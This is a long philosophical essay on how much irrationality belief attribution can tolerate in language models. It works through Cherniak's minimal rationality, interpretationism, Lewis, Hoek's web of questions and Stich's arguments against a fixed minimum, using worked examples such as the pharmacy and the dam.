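# How much irrationality belief attribution can tolerate in AI systems

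## What it means to say a model believes something, and why errors raise doubt

Belief attribution is explaining or predicting what a system does by saying what it takes to be true. Suppose Ana wants to collect a prescription today and believes that the pharmacy, a twenty-minute walk from her office, closes at six. A colleague who knows this can predict that she will leave by about twenty to six without knowing anything about her brain. Many people now talk the same way about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user who mentions a peanut allergy and then asks for a dinner recipe expects one without peanuts, and would naturally explain that expectation by saying that the chatbot believes the user is allergic.

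Philosophers dispute whether "believes" is the right word for language models, partly because of their mistakes. Language models contradict themselves, miss plain consequences of their own statements, and invent facts. If a person did this often enough, listeners would wonder whether he held any view on the matter. But everyone makes some mistakes of this sort, and hardly anyone concludes that people have no beliefs. How much irrationality can a system show before it no longer makes sense to say it has beliefs, and do language models show that much?

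### Interpretationism

To predict when Ana will leave, a colleague has to know her belief and her desire, and also assume that she will combine them sensibly. She has to subtract twenty minutes from six o'clock, see that she must leave by 5:40, and then leave. Without that assumption, knowing what she believes and wants would not help the colleague predict what she will do.

Interpretationism is the theory that this assumption is part of what belief is. On this view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense as rational, given those beliefs and desires. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's 1981 statement of the theory, that anything whose behaviour we predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

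Davidson approached belief attribution through what he and David Lewis called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter starts out knowing nothing of a person's beliefs, desires or meanings and has to work them all out together. David Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Davidson allowed the interpreter only behavioural evidence, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the system. The difference is mostly theoretical for people, but researchers can record every number in a language model's network as it computes an answer. The inner workings behind a mistake are therefore evidence about what the model believes on Lewis's account, but not on Davidson's.

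Recent writers have restated the theory with language models in mind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, keep the assumption of rationality. On their version, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has them and is rational. They add that this requires no consciousness, intelligence or particular kind of inner state, only the right overall patterns in behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise a 2025 formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour sufficiently well. Because "sufficiently" is a matter of degree, this leaves room for some mistakes. But the beliefs must also form a coherent and fairly simple set. Without that condition, an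 interpreter could fit any record of behaviour by adding a special belief to cover each mistake.

The main rival view, representationalism, locates belief in inner states that carry information and guide what the system does. Rationality still matters on this view because it helps determine which inner states count as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for a state inside a language model to count as belief-like: it should mostly track the truth, cohere logically with the model's other such states, work the same way across subject matters, and affect the output. Researchers had trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell when a model was processing a true statement. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes failed the coherence condition. They did worse than chance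 on the negations of the statements they had learned from, so they had not learned to detect truth. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, later work avoids many of these problems, though researchers still disagree about whether the models have beliefs.

### How an error counts against belief

Suppose Ana is still at her desk at six. She may not believe that the pharmacy closes at six, she may no longer want the prescription, or she may have both the belief and the desire but have failed to act on them. Her behaviour alone cannot settle which. Her colleague normally ignores the last possibility, and so can infer that Ana lacks either the belief or the desire. Any inference from what Ana does to what she believes depends on assuming that she is rational. Each time the colleague has to conclude that Ana simply made a mistake,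 that assumption has failed, and it deserves a little less trust the next time.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone with a given belief acts in a certain way 95 times in 100, and someone without it does so 5 times in 100. Seeing the act once then multiplies the odds that the person has the belief by 19. If the figures are 60 and 40, one act multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the person must act this way at least eight more times than they fail to before the evidence is stronger than the single act was in the first case. At 50 and 50, no number of such acts is evidence either way. Moderate unreliability therefore makes beliefs harder to establish, but it doesn't show that there are none. This calculation assumes that mistakes are random. If a system makes the same mistake every time, the interpreter will be misled however many observations of that sort they make.

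This is the reasoning behind the rationality constraint, the thesis that something must be rational to some minimum degree to count as having beliefs. The thesis doesn't specify that degree or which mistakes matter, and mistakes can violate at least three different norms.

Consistency is the norm against believing both a claim and its denial. A chatbot seems to break this norm when it says yes when asked whether a bridge opened before 1900 and, a moment later, says yes when asked whether it opened after 1900.

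Another norm is to believe what follows from one's existing beliefs. Models appear to violate it in the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that require "B is A".

The last norm is that beliefs should be adopted and dropped according to the evidence. Friedman and Duede use it to separate belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept her client's innocence for the length of a trial. What she accepts depends on what is at stake, whereas her beliefs stay the same across settings unless the evidence changes. By this test, a chatbot that agrees with whichever user is currently insisting looks more like it is accepting claims than believing them.

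A belief can be false without breaking any of these norms. If the pharmacy changed its hours yesterday, Ana is wrong about six o'clock but still rational. A model that repeats an error common in its training text may be in the same position. The case is different only if the model makes a claim it had no evidence for, or sticks to one despite good evidence against it.

Nobody fully satisfies the norms. An ideally rational person would draw every useful valid inference from their beliefs and remove every inconsistency among them. Weaker versions of the constraint usually start from the work of Christopher Cherniak, who requires a believer to draw some of these inferences and remove some of the inconsistencies. Stephen Stich sets no minimum and asks whether the system is relevantly like us, errors included. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue by Jessica posted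 on a statistics blog in January 2026, the audience objects when a speaker uses the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that it is not clear people's beliefs are consistent either, and that what people report depends on how they are asked.

Suppose Ana says that the pharmacy closes at six, looks at the clock, and sets off at five to six. Her colleague could draw one of three conclusions. The mildest is that Ana believes what she said but failed to work out that she would arrive too late. This would make her a bounded believer, someone who has beliefs but reasons from them only within limits of time, memory and attention. The second is that she never believed it and was only repeating a notice she had once seen. This is local defeat, in which the error shows that she lacks one particular belief but doesn't count against her others. The third is global defeat, the conclusion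 that she has no beliefs at all. That would be absurd for Ana, since thousands of other predictions about her come out right. A language model has no such lifelong record, and critics do sometimes conclude from a handful of strange mistakes that a model has no beliefs.

Each verdict implies different future behavior. If Ana lacks the belief, she should make mistakes wherever it matters. For example, she will also fail to warn a friend who is heading to the pharmacy at seven. If she is a bounded believer, she should make more mistakes when the reasoning is long or she is in a hurry, and fewer when she has time and can work things out on paper. If the defeat is global, no set of beliefs helps to predict her behavior on any subject. A single error is rarely enough to choose between these verdicts, and the choice can change as cases accumulate. Enough local defeats across enough subjects would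 be nearly equivalent to a global one, though there is no agreed number at which that happens.

### How a language model comes by its answers

Deciding between the verdicts for a language model takes some knowledge of how it works. A model is a network of simple numerical units, and the strengths of the connections between them are called weights. For any input text, the weights determine the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

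Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pre-training, they give the network the beginning of a passage and adjust the weights slightly so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026), a network given "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, gradually comes to assign a higher probability to "way". The training text often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers therefore train it on examples of good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

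Pre-training involves no direct pressure toward truth or consistency. The text includes writing by astronomers and by people who think the Earth is flat, and a good predictor of text has to be able to continue both. Inferring from this that a model can only imitate believers is an example of what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores post-training. They think researchers have to test the trained model, and they warn that test performance is only fallible evidence of competence, the underlying ability. A model may pass because its training text contained the answers, or fail for reasons unrelated to that ability.

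A model can draw on information stored in its weights during training and on information in its context, the text it is currently processing. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, when a model continues "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball", the name comes from the context and the link between the name and the sport comes from the weights. The weights do not change during a conversation, so a user can correct a chatbot, see it use the correction for an hour, and get the old mistake back in a new conversation, unless the product saves notes and inserts them into the later text. This is an odd case under the norm of answering to evidence. The nearest human comparison is probably amnesia rather than stubbornness, because the model responded well to the correction within the first conversation but not at all in the next.

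Answers also vary between runs, because a chatbot normally produces text by sampling. The program picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. If a model has a 0.7 chance of answering yes to a question and a 0.3 chance of answering no, two fresh runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even with the same weights and question. Such disagreement is weak evidence of inconsistent beliefs. It might reflect something more like uncertainty, although it is contentious whether the probability of a word can be treated as a degree of belief in a claim.

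Goldstein and Lederman accept that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts a model well across all its conversations. Beckmann and Butlin think one of the stronger candidates for a believer is the model as it runs in a single conversation. If they are right, two chats that give opposite answers are more like two people disagreeing than one person being inconsistent. This view avoids the inconsistency, but a hospital that wants to know what a model believes about drug doses wants an answer that will still hold in the next conversation. Friedman and Duede also treat stability across contexts as part of what separates belief from acceptance.

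The most advanced models also undergo reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through intermediate steps in text. Each run of the network can do only a limited amount of computation, but writing out steps lets the model use the result of one run as input to the next. Millière and Buckner report that models trained this way consistently beat ordinary ones on reasoning tasks, and that no single run can solve some problems whose steps must be done in order. An error that disappears when the model can write out steps therefore looks like the error of a bounded believer. However, the written steps are not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. The same survey cites experiments in which the logical validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and others in which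 training on nonsensical steps still improved performance.

Some philosophers and scientists deny that language models have beliefs for reasons unrelated to the models' errors. One objection is that the models have no senses or body, so their words may not be about anything. Other objections are that the models are "stochastic parrots", trained only to predict the next word, or that they recite what they have memorised. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the objections about senses, parroting and memorisation fail as they stand, though other writers disagree. The objections about senses, bodies and parroting would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake, so evidence about errors cannot settle them, and the following sections leave them aside.

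## Philosophical arguments that belief needs a minimum of rationality

The best-known attempt to say how much rationality a believer needs is Christopher Cherniak's. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) starts from the fact that people predict one another quite well by attributing beliefs and desires, and illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and she runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes knows nothing about her nervous system. He assumes that she takes smoke as a sign of fire, knows that fire destroys photographs, wants to keep hers, and will act accordingly. How rational does she have to be for his plan to work?

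### No rationality and perfect rationality

Cherniak concludes that if belief required no rationality at all, attributing beliefs would yield virtually no predictions, and no behaviour could ever count against the attribution. The simplest theory without a rationality requirement is the assent theory, on which people believe all and only the statements they would affirm. The theory is tempting for chatbots because the easiest way to find out what a chatbot believes is to ask it. Suppose a man standing below a dam affirms that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. On the assent theory, he need not conclude that the dam will break, and he need not run, even if he wants to live. Knowing his beliefs would let us predict how he answers questions and almost nothing else.

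People can have beliefs without being perfectly rational. A perfectly rational believer would take every action that, according to their beliefs, would help satisfy their desires, and so would make every useful deduction, however hard. Many mathematicians have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. None of them has found out, yet nobody concludes that they don't believe the axioms.

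The same goes for removing inconsistencies. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a truth table, with a row for every combination of true and false, and look for a row on which all the beliefs are true. Two independent propositions need four rows, three need eight, and 138 need 2<sup>138</sup>, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. In a 1986 book, Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. If a proton is roughly 10<sup>-15</sup> metres wide, the machine would check some 1.9 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows, a little over half of the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives a similar figure for 140 beliefs, 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, but wrongly describes it as the number of pairs to compare. There are only 9,730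 pairs, and checking them is not enough, because beliefs can be consistent two at a time and inconsistent all together. Computer programs that use less crude methods than truth tables settle many much larger problems quickly, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

Cherniak calls this situation, in which memory, computing power and time all have fixed limits, the finitary predicament. He points out that any computer is in it, and that a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, working until the heat death of the universe, would be too. If belief required perfect rationality, then, nothing in the physical world would have beliefs. He thinks some philosophers treat beliefs as useful fictions partly because they set a standard that no one could meet, and so had to say that attributions of belief are never strictly true.

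He adds that even trying to meet the standard would be irrational. For example, the man below the dam has more important things to do than work out every consequence of the dam being wet.

### The minimal conditions

People do predict each other by attributing beliefs, and neither extreme would allow this, so Cherniak infers that we must be using a standard somewhere in between. Under his minimal general rationality condition, an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions, meaning those that would tend to satisfy its desires according to its own beliefs. Someone who drinks poison believing it is water therefore meets this condition.

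An agent who never drew conclusions could not work out what to do, so Cherniak's minimal inference condition requires an agent with beliefs to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently useful. An agent can fail this condition by attempting useful inferences and never succeeding, or by making sound inferences that are never useful. Cherniak's example of the second failure is a creature that spends its time deducing "p and p" from "p", then "p and p and p", and so on. Its inferences are sound, but he denies that it has beliefs.

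The minimal consistency condition requires that an agent would eliminate some, though not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among its beliefs. This covers hidden inconsistencies as well as flat contradictions. For example, it is inconsistent to believe that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that the dam will not break, although no two of these beliefs contradict each other. Without this condition, we could again predict nothing by attributing a belief to an agent, since the agent might also have a contrary belief and act on that.

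These conditions alone are too easy to meet. Suppose a device picks one of a hundred actions at random every minute, and we claim that it wants tea and believes that pressing the kettle's switch will help. After five hours there is a 95 per cent chance that it has pressed the switch at least once, and so attempted an appropriate action. We could credit it with almost any belief in the same way. Cherniak therefore adds a requirement of "negative rationality", that the agent must also refrain from enough actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. The device fails this requirement because it performs the other 99 actions just as often. The conditions also cover what the agent would do in other circumstances, so a lucky run of appropriate actions does not satisfy them.

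A chatbot that gives a sensible answer now and then easily meets the positive conditions. To apply the negative condition, we also have to count the senseless answers, so a collection of a model's most impressive replies or its silliest mistakes is poor evidence of whether it has beliefs.

The argument assumes that what would make attributions of belief useless would also make them false, and not everyone will accept this step. Interpretationists can accept it, but a representationalist could hold that a creature might have real beliefs so badly connected to its behaviour that knowing them would not help us predict anything. Stich accepts that the standard for belief must be far below perfect rationality, but he has expressed some scepticism that attributions would be useless for prediction without any minimum. Even if the step is sound, the argument shows only that a believer must make some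 inferences and need not make all of them. Cherniak acknowledges this, describing the inference condition as picking out a cluster of inferences, any of which a believer might fail to make, with the possible exception of a core of obvious ones.

### Dennett's objection and the theory of feasible inferences

Dennett had raised this difficulty ten years earlier, in his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems". Perfection is at least not an arbitrary standard, but if the standard is lower, he asked, "what will guide our choice?" He wondered why a person must believe one set of the consequences of their beliefs rather than another, and whether that set is the same for all earthlings, or for all ten-year-old girls.

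Cherniak replies that psychology guides the choice of which inferences to expect. Anyone who attributes beliefs has a rough theory of which inferences people find easy, and expects them to make the easy ones. Most people can get from "if it rains, the dam will break" to "if the dam hasn't broken, it hasn't rained". Fewer can get from ∃x∀y(Fx → Gy), which means that there is something such that if it is F then everything is G, to ∀xFx → ∀xGx, which means that if everything is F then everything is G. Both inferences are valid, but failing to make the easier one is much stronger evidence that someone does not believe the premise.

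Missing an easy inference is much stronger evidence against belief than missing a hard one. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who believe a premise miss a certain easy inference 5 times in 100, and that people who don't believe it never reach the conclusion. Missing the inference then multiplies the odds that someone believes the premise by 0.05. If the inference is so hard that even believers miss it 98 times in 100, missing it multiplies the odds by 0.98, which barely changes them. Cherniak therefore rejects another of Dennett's remarks, from 1976, that our grounds for attributing any beliefs at all weaken as we uncover irrationality. Failing to make an inference that would take longer than the universe will last is no evidence against belief, as long as the person makes enough easier ones.

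A theory of feasible inferences also helps separate what people ought to infer from what they must infer to have beliefs. Cherniak thinks people ought to make all and only the inferences that are sound, feasible for them, and useful by their own lights, though nobody manages this. He imagines someone who proves that p implies q, later proves p, and then fails to notice that q follows, even though the next proof needs q. This person has made a mistake but still believes p. So an error can deserve criticism without casting doubt on the belief, and saying that a chatbot has beliefs doesn't defend its reasoning.

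### Memory and compartments

How hard an inference is depends partly on whether the person is thinking of the premises at the same time. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, relies on the standard division between short-term memory, which holds what someone is thinking about now, and long-term memory, which holds everything else. He puts the capacity of short-term memory at about six items. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but its contents are nearly inert, because a belief has to come into short-term memory before a person can reason from it or act on it.

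Cherniak's example is a man called Smith who wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and lights a match to look inside. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, since he has lit bonfires that way, and that his match has a flame, since he keeps his fingers away from the tip. He does not want to die. Cherniak's explanation is that Smith has filed matches under "means of lighting" for the moment, and that he did not open the file "means of ignition", which holds his knowledge about petrol.

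Cherniak argues against saying that Smith did not believe, at the fatal moment, that his match had a flame, which would be a case of local defeat. People often act in ways that don't suit a belief and then, a moment later, in ways that do. If every lapse showed that the belief was absent, they would have to keep losing it and getting it back. It is simpler to say that they had it throughout and sometimes failed to recall it. His argument is persuasive when the successes are frequent and the lapses follow a pattern, but much weaker when someone uses a supposed belief only when another person prompts them with it.

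Dividing memory into an active and an inert part produces two standards of rationality, and the stricter one applies to beliefs under consideration. Jones is working through a long derivation and has proved that a = b and, some pages later, that b = c. He can believe both and still wonder whether a = c. But if he has both firmly in mind and cannot see that a = c, we start to suspect that he hasn't understood. Cherniak thinks the stricter standard holds for any creature with a similar memory, because errors accumulate in the inert part and the creature can correct them only in the active part. If it reasoned no better there, it would not be rational enough to have beliefs. He cites the psychologist William McGuire, who had looked for experimental support for a "Socratic effect", in which people become more consistent merely by stating their views on related questions.

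He also defends the division of memory into files, or compartments, which led to Smith's mistake. Nobody can search all of their memory before each decision, so they must look only where something relevant is likely to be. This works because people keep related beliefs together, but they miss connections between files. A decade or more before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear patches in cultures of bacteria and that a clear patch means no bacteria are growing. According to Cherniak, they had apparently stored the first fact as a tip about contamination and the second as theory, and did not think of moulds as a source of medicines.

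A system's memory can be too compartmentalized. If the files are many and tiny, the system breaks up into unrelated fragments. If there are a few large files and little information passes between them, Cherniak says we may feel we are dealing with a split personality. This is a reason to take seriously Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that the believer is the model as it runs in a single conversation, because two conversations that cannot share information are as separate as two compartments can be.

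### What replaces human psychology for a machine

Both theories that fix Cherniak's standard describe human beings. He says that the memory model does not hold for all rational agents, and *Feasible Inferences* (Cherniak, 1981) makes a similar point about reasoning. Very little of the theory of which inferences are easy for a typical person can be shown in advance to apply to every agent. A rational agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular inference is required.

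Cherniak's standard is generous to machines because it gives no special weight to which inferences people find easy or hard. Suppose a program can prove difficult theorems but regularly fails at an inference any child would make. On Cherniak's view, that failure need not count more against its having beliefs than a person's failure to prove the theorems would, even though a person with the program's abilities would baffle us and we would probably suspect him of reciting the proofs.

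*The Universality of Logic* objects that if all rational creatures share some logical abilities, no correct theory of a rational creature can list those abilities as too difficult for it. A system that lacked one of them would then have no beliefs, however well it did at everything else. The obvious candidate is modus ponens, the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". The disagreement matters for language models because it decides whether a single kind of error could rule out all beliefs in a system. Settling it would require showing that a particular ability is indispensable, and the fact that people find it easy is not enough to show that.

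Even if Cherniak is right, we need a separate theory of which inferences are feasible for a machine, and we might invent one to fit its errors. Anyone can list the questions a model gets wrong and declare those inferences infeasible for it, but the same could be done for a device that answers at random. A theory of feasible inferences explains errors only if it also predicts new errors and successes. For people, the evidence includes how long they take and how they do when they are tired or have a pencil. For a language model, it might include how its errors change with the number of steps a problem needs and with the chance to write those steps down.

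The memory theory also needs a replacement. A model's context is only loosely comparable to short-term memory, and its weights to long-term memory. If the comparison held, failing to combine two statements in the same short prompt would be worse than failing to combine two facts that the model learned in training. But a context can be as long as a book, while short-term memory holds about six items, and two sentences that are three hundred pages apart are not obviously "under consideration" together. Information in the weights can also affect the output without first being written into the context, as the Michael Jordan example shows. Researchers would therefore have to find out by experiment where the stricter standard begins for a language model.

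### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

Davidson is often read as offering a standard of rationality that does not depend on the believer's psychology. His claim that we can only attribute beliefs sensibly if we find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in a person's behaviour, beliefs and desires sounds close to Cherniak's view, but his discussion of preferences is stricter. Suppose that a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, all at the same time. Davidson did not think we could clearly say what would convince us of this, because preferences only make sense against a coherent background. Cherniak replies that people do have preferences like these, and that inconsistency is often the best explanation of what they say and do. A man who chooses between two drinks at a time, on different occasions, may never compare all three.

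Davidson could accept the example and still insist that most of the man's attitudes must be coherent for us to identify any of them. This weaker claim is more plausible, and it explains why a few contradictions in a model's answers don't settle whether it has beliefs. But it leaves open how to treat a model that contradicts itself often on some subjects and rarely on others.

Dennett offers a method, whereas Davidson offers only a general requirement. *Belief and Bounded Rationality* (Jago, 2006) quotes Dennett's later advice to start with "the idea of perfect rationality" and revise downwards as circumstances dictate. For example, someone predicting a chess player's move would first assume that she will find the best one, and expect less of her if she doesn't. When a mistake has no rational explanation, such as a vendor giving the wrong change, Dennett sees no need to look for beliefs and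 desires behind it. He would explain it from what he calls the design stance, by asking how the system works and what went wrong.

Jago objects that there is no good way to revise the assumption of perfect rationality to fit real people. A chess player with little time misses a win that follows from the rules and the position, both of which she knows. Her mistake isn't a malfunction, because she can give a good reason for it, that she could only look a few moves ahead. The method ought to predict this, but we can't work out from the idea of perfect rationality how many moves ahead she will look. Nor can we make a single adjustment for all subjects, because a mathematician who has worked for months on a theorem holds beliefs in that area that depend on very long chains of reasoning, and may have trouble with much shorter ones elsewhere. Jago's alternative is to start from a small stock of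 beliefs and add what the agent could derive with a given amount of effort. His guiding principle is that we shouldn't attribute beliefs to people that they could not assent to, given their cognitive limitations. He thinks perfect rationality describes people's commitments rather than their beliefs, where commitments are the claims they would have to accept or else give up something they had said.

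The distinction between being committed to a claim and believing it is helpful for chatbots. If a model's statements imply something it denies, the user is entitled to complain, because those statements commit the model to the conclusion. But this doesn't show that the model believed the conclusion, or that it didn't believe the statements.

Lewis derived a rationality constraint from the meaning of the word "belief". He held that we have a common-sense theory of the mind, and that "belief" and "desire" refer to whatever states fill the roles the theory describes. An important part of those roles is that beliefs and desires together tend to cause behaviour that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. States that never did so would not be beliefs, just as a drug that never relieved pain would not be a painkiller. But Lewis required the states to fill the roles only near enough,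 not perfectly. His argument gives the constraint a basis other than its usefulness in prediction, although "near enough" is no more precise than "some but not all".

Lewis also allowed for inconsistent beliefs, and used himself as an example. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that his beliefs had been in fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments had guided him on different occasions. These fragments are much like Cherniak's compartments, but Cherniak allowed for contradictions within a compartment, and expected only that people would notice more of these than of the contradictions between compartments.

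### Hoek's web of questions

Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, tries to replace the vague boundary with a sharp one. He takes from Cherniak the idea that minimally rational people believe the direct consequences of their beliefs and avoid blatant inconsistencies. The difficulty is in saying which consequences are direct. If every small step counts, a long enough series of them will reach the most remote theorem, and the standard becomes perfect rationality again. Hoek therefore includes only steps that take no effort, since a long series of them still takes no effort. The clearest example is the step from "tigers and zebras are striped" to "tigers are striped".

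Even this is too demanding under one common way of representing beliefs, which treats the content of a belief as the set of possible situations in which the belief is true. Two claims that are true in exactly the same situations then count as one belief. If p entails q, p is true in exactly the same situations as "p and q", so anyone who believes p already believes "p and q". If believing "p and q" also means believing q, everyone would believe every consequence of each of their beliefs.

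Hoek escapes by treating beliefs as answers to questions. He represents a question as a division of the possible situations into cells, one for each complete answer, and a belief as a question together with the cells that the believer has not ruled out. A question contains another if settling the first would settle the second, as "What date is it?" contains "What month is it?" A belief is part of another if the other entails it and is about a question that contains its question. Minimally rational people then have to satisfy three conditions:

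- They believe every part of what they believe.
- If they have a view about a question, it incorporates their beliefs about every question that it contains.
- They do not believe the absurd answer, the one that rules out every situation.

Anyone who believes that it is 13 March must believe that it is March. But in an example that Hoek takes from Robert Stalnaker, King William believed that England could avoid war with France, which entails that it could avoid nuclear war with France. He did not believe that it could avoid nuclear war, because that answers a question nobody in his day could ask.

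The conditions allow some ordinary inconsistency. Joe can be minimally rational while believing that he is free on Wednesday, that he has to go to Sarah's party, and that the party is on Wednesday, because these beliefs answer separate questions. But he can't believe both that he has to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday and that he is free on Wednesday when the party takes place, because these beliefs give conflicting answers to a question they share. Hoek thinks this improves on the view that beliefs come in isolated fragments, which would let someone believe a claim in one fragment and its denial in another. If that were normal, we could infer very little about what people don't believe from what they do believe.

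He also uses questions to explain why some inferences are hard. A person may lack the concepts to ask the question, may be unable to handle a question that big, or may not realise which question to ask. For example, combining 138 independent yes-or-no questions gives a single question with 2<sup>138</sup> cells, as many as the rows in Cherniak's truth table. How big a question someone can handle depends on their psychology. But the three conditions themselves do not mention human memory or human difficulties, so they are easier than Cherniak's to apply to a machine.

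Suppose a model has learned that Paul is going to Paris next week. Hoek would distinguish holding this as an answer to "Where is Paul going next week?" from holding it as an answer to "When is Paul going to Paris?" If the model answers the first question correctly and has no view about the second, it has not broken any of his conditions. If its answer to the second is that Paul is going in six months' time and not before, it has contradicted itself on whether Paul is going to Paris next week, a question that is part of both. A test that marks both a missing answer and a contradictory one as wrong would miss this difference. But one such contradiction would not show that the model has no beliefs. Hoek claims only that ordinary people mostly meet his conditions, and his sharp line between minimally rational and irrational beliefs does not determine how often a system can cross it and still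 be a believer.

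## Philosophical arguments that belief needs no such minimum

Some philosophers think that any fixed minimum is a mistake. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, starts from an odd consequence of Dennett's early view that anything with beliefs must be fully rational. If that view were right, no experiment could show that people regularly reason badly. To infer is to form new beliefs from old ones, so people who did it irrationally would have no beliefs and therefore would not be inferring at all. Psychologists had by then spent more than a decade recording what looked like this kind of bad reasoning, and Stich sided with them.

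### The similarity account

Stich replies that we often and easily describe people as holding irrational beliefs. In the selection task, where people must pick the cards to inspect to test a rule, most choose the wrong cards, and some defend their choice vigorously. They understand the instructions, so the obvious description is that they wrongly believe they need to see those cards.

Dennett's view gets some support from the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that blatant inconsistency is the best sign that we have misdescribed someone's beliefs. If a neighbour seems to say that it is raining and that it isn't, we suspect that we misheard him. Stich accepts the remark but argues that it holds because, when we attribute beliefs, we presuppose that the other person is similar to us in relevant ways. We can imagine choosing the wrong cards ourselves, so that mistake doesn't make us doubt our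 description of someone's beliefs. A flat contradiction about the weather does, because we can't imagine sincerely asserting one. Both theories explain why flat contradictions trouble us, but only Stich's explains why ordinary mistakes don't.

Stich began working out this idea in an earlier paper, "On the Ascription of Content", and returned to it in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. There he argues that we describe other people's beliefs by relating them to beliefs we might have ourselves. If a colleague says that Ana believes the pharmacy closes at six, the colleague means, roughly, that Ana is in a state with the same content as the one that would lead the colleague to say sincerely "the pharmacy closes at six". The description also presupposes that Ana's mind has a certain layout, in which perception and inference produce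 beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action. A machine could therefore differ from us in its layout, or have the same layout and make different mistakes. Stich's phrase "in relevant ways" leaves open how much either difference matters.

Richard Grandy had proposed a similar rule for interpreters, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this principle, we interpret people so that their beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world much as ours do. Suppose the pharmacy now closes at seven, and Ana has seen only the old notice. The principle of humanity has us attribute to her the belief that the old hours still apply, because we would believe that in her place. A rule that made her right as often as possible would instead have us say she knows the new hours. By the same reasoning, the principle of humanity lets us attribute a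 false belief to a model that repeats a falsehood common in its training text.

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich widened his attack to everyone who thinks that widespread irrationality is impossible, whether for conceptual or biological reasons. But he accepted that belief needs some minimal rationality, and Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, list the book among the defences of the rationality constraint. The similarity account is therefore less permissive than it sounds, since an error can still defeat an attribution of belief, depending on how it compares with our own errors.

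### Would natural selection or training guarantee rational believers?

The biological argument also comes from Dennett, who suggested that we could treat creatures from another planet as believers if we knew that natural selection had shaped them. In Stich's fuller version, creatures with more true beliefs cope better, so natural selection favours ways of reasoning that mostly lead to true beliefs. Such ways of reasoning are rational, so creatures that evolved by natural selection, including us, reason rationally.

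Stich rejects both premises. Against the claim that selection favours true beliefs, he cites experiments by John Garcia and colleagues, who gave rats distinctively flavoured food or water and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage or food pellets of the same size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they tended to avoid the more novel one, even if they had eaten the other more recently. They behaved as if they believed anything with that taste would make them deathly ill.

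In the laboratory this belief, if it is one, is false, and Stich suspects that it would usually be false in the wild too, because rats catch many illnesses that have nothing to do with flavoured food. But selection could still favour it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new food causes only one in ten of the illnesses that follow it, and that a rat loses 1 unit by avoiding a harmless food and 50 by eating a poisonous one again. The rat then loses 0.9 units on average by avoiding the food and 5 by eating it, so it does better with a belief that is false nine times in ten. Stich doesn't need to be right about wild rats, since his point is that such a result would not surprise a biologist. His argument also survives if rats have only aversions and no beliefs, because selection could shape inferences in the same way.

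Stich objects to the other premise because a way of reasoning can work well where it evolved and badly elsewhere. One species of toad can learn from a single trial not to eat a noxious millipede, but keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full. Stich accepts that it is unclear what counts as rational for a toad, and thinks people are a better example. They expect causes to resemble their effects, which may once have been a useful rule of thumb but is a poor guide to the causes of cancer. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, add that hunting and gathering requires some logic, but not enough to stop people from contradicting themselves or to make them good at statistics.

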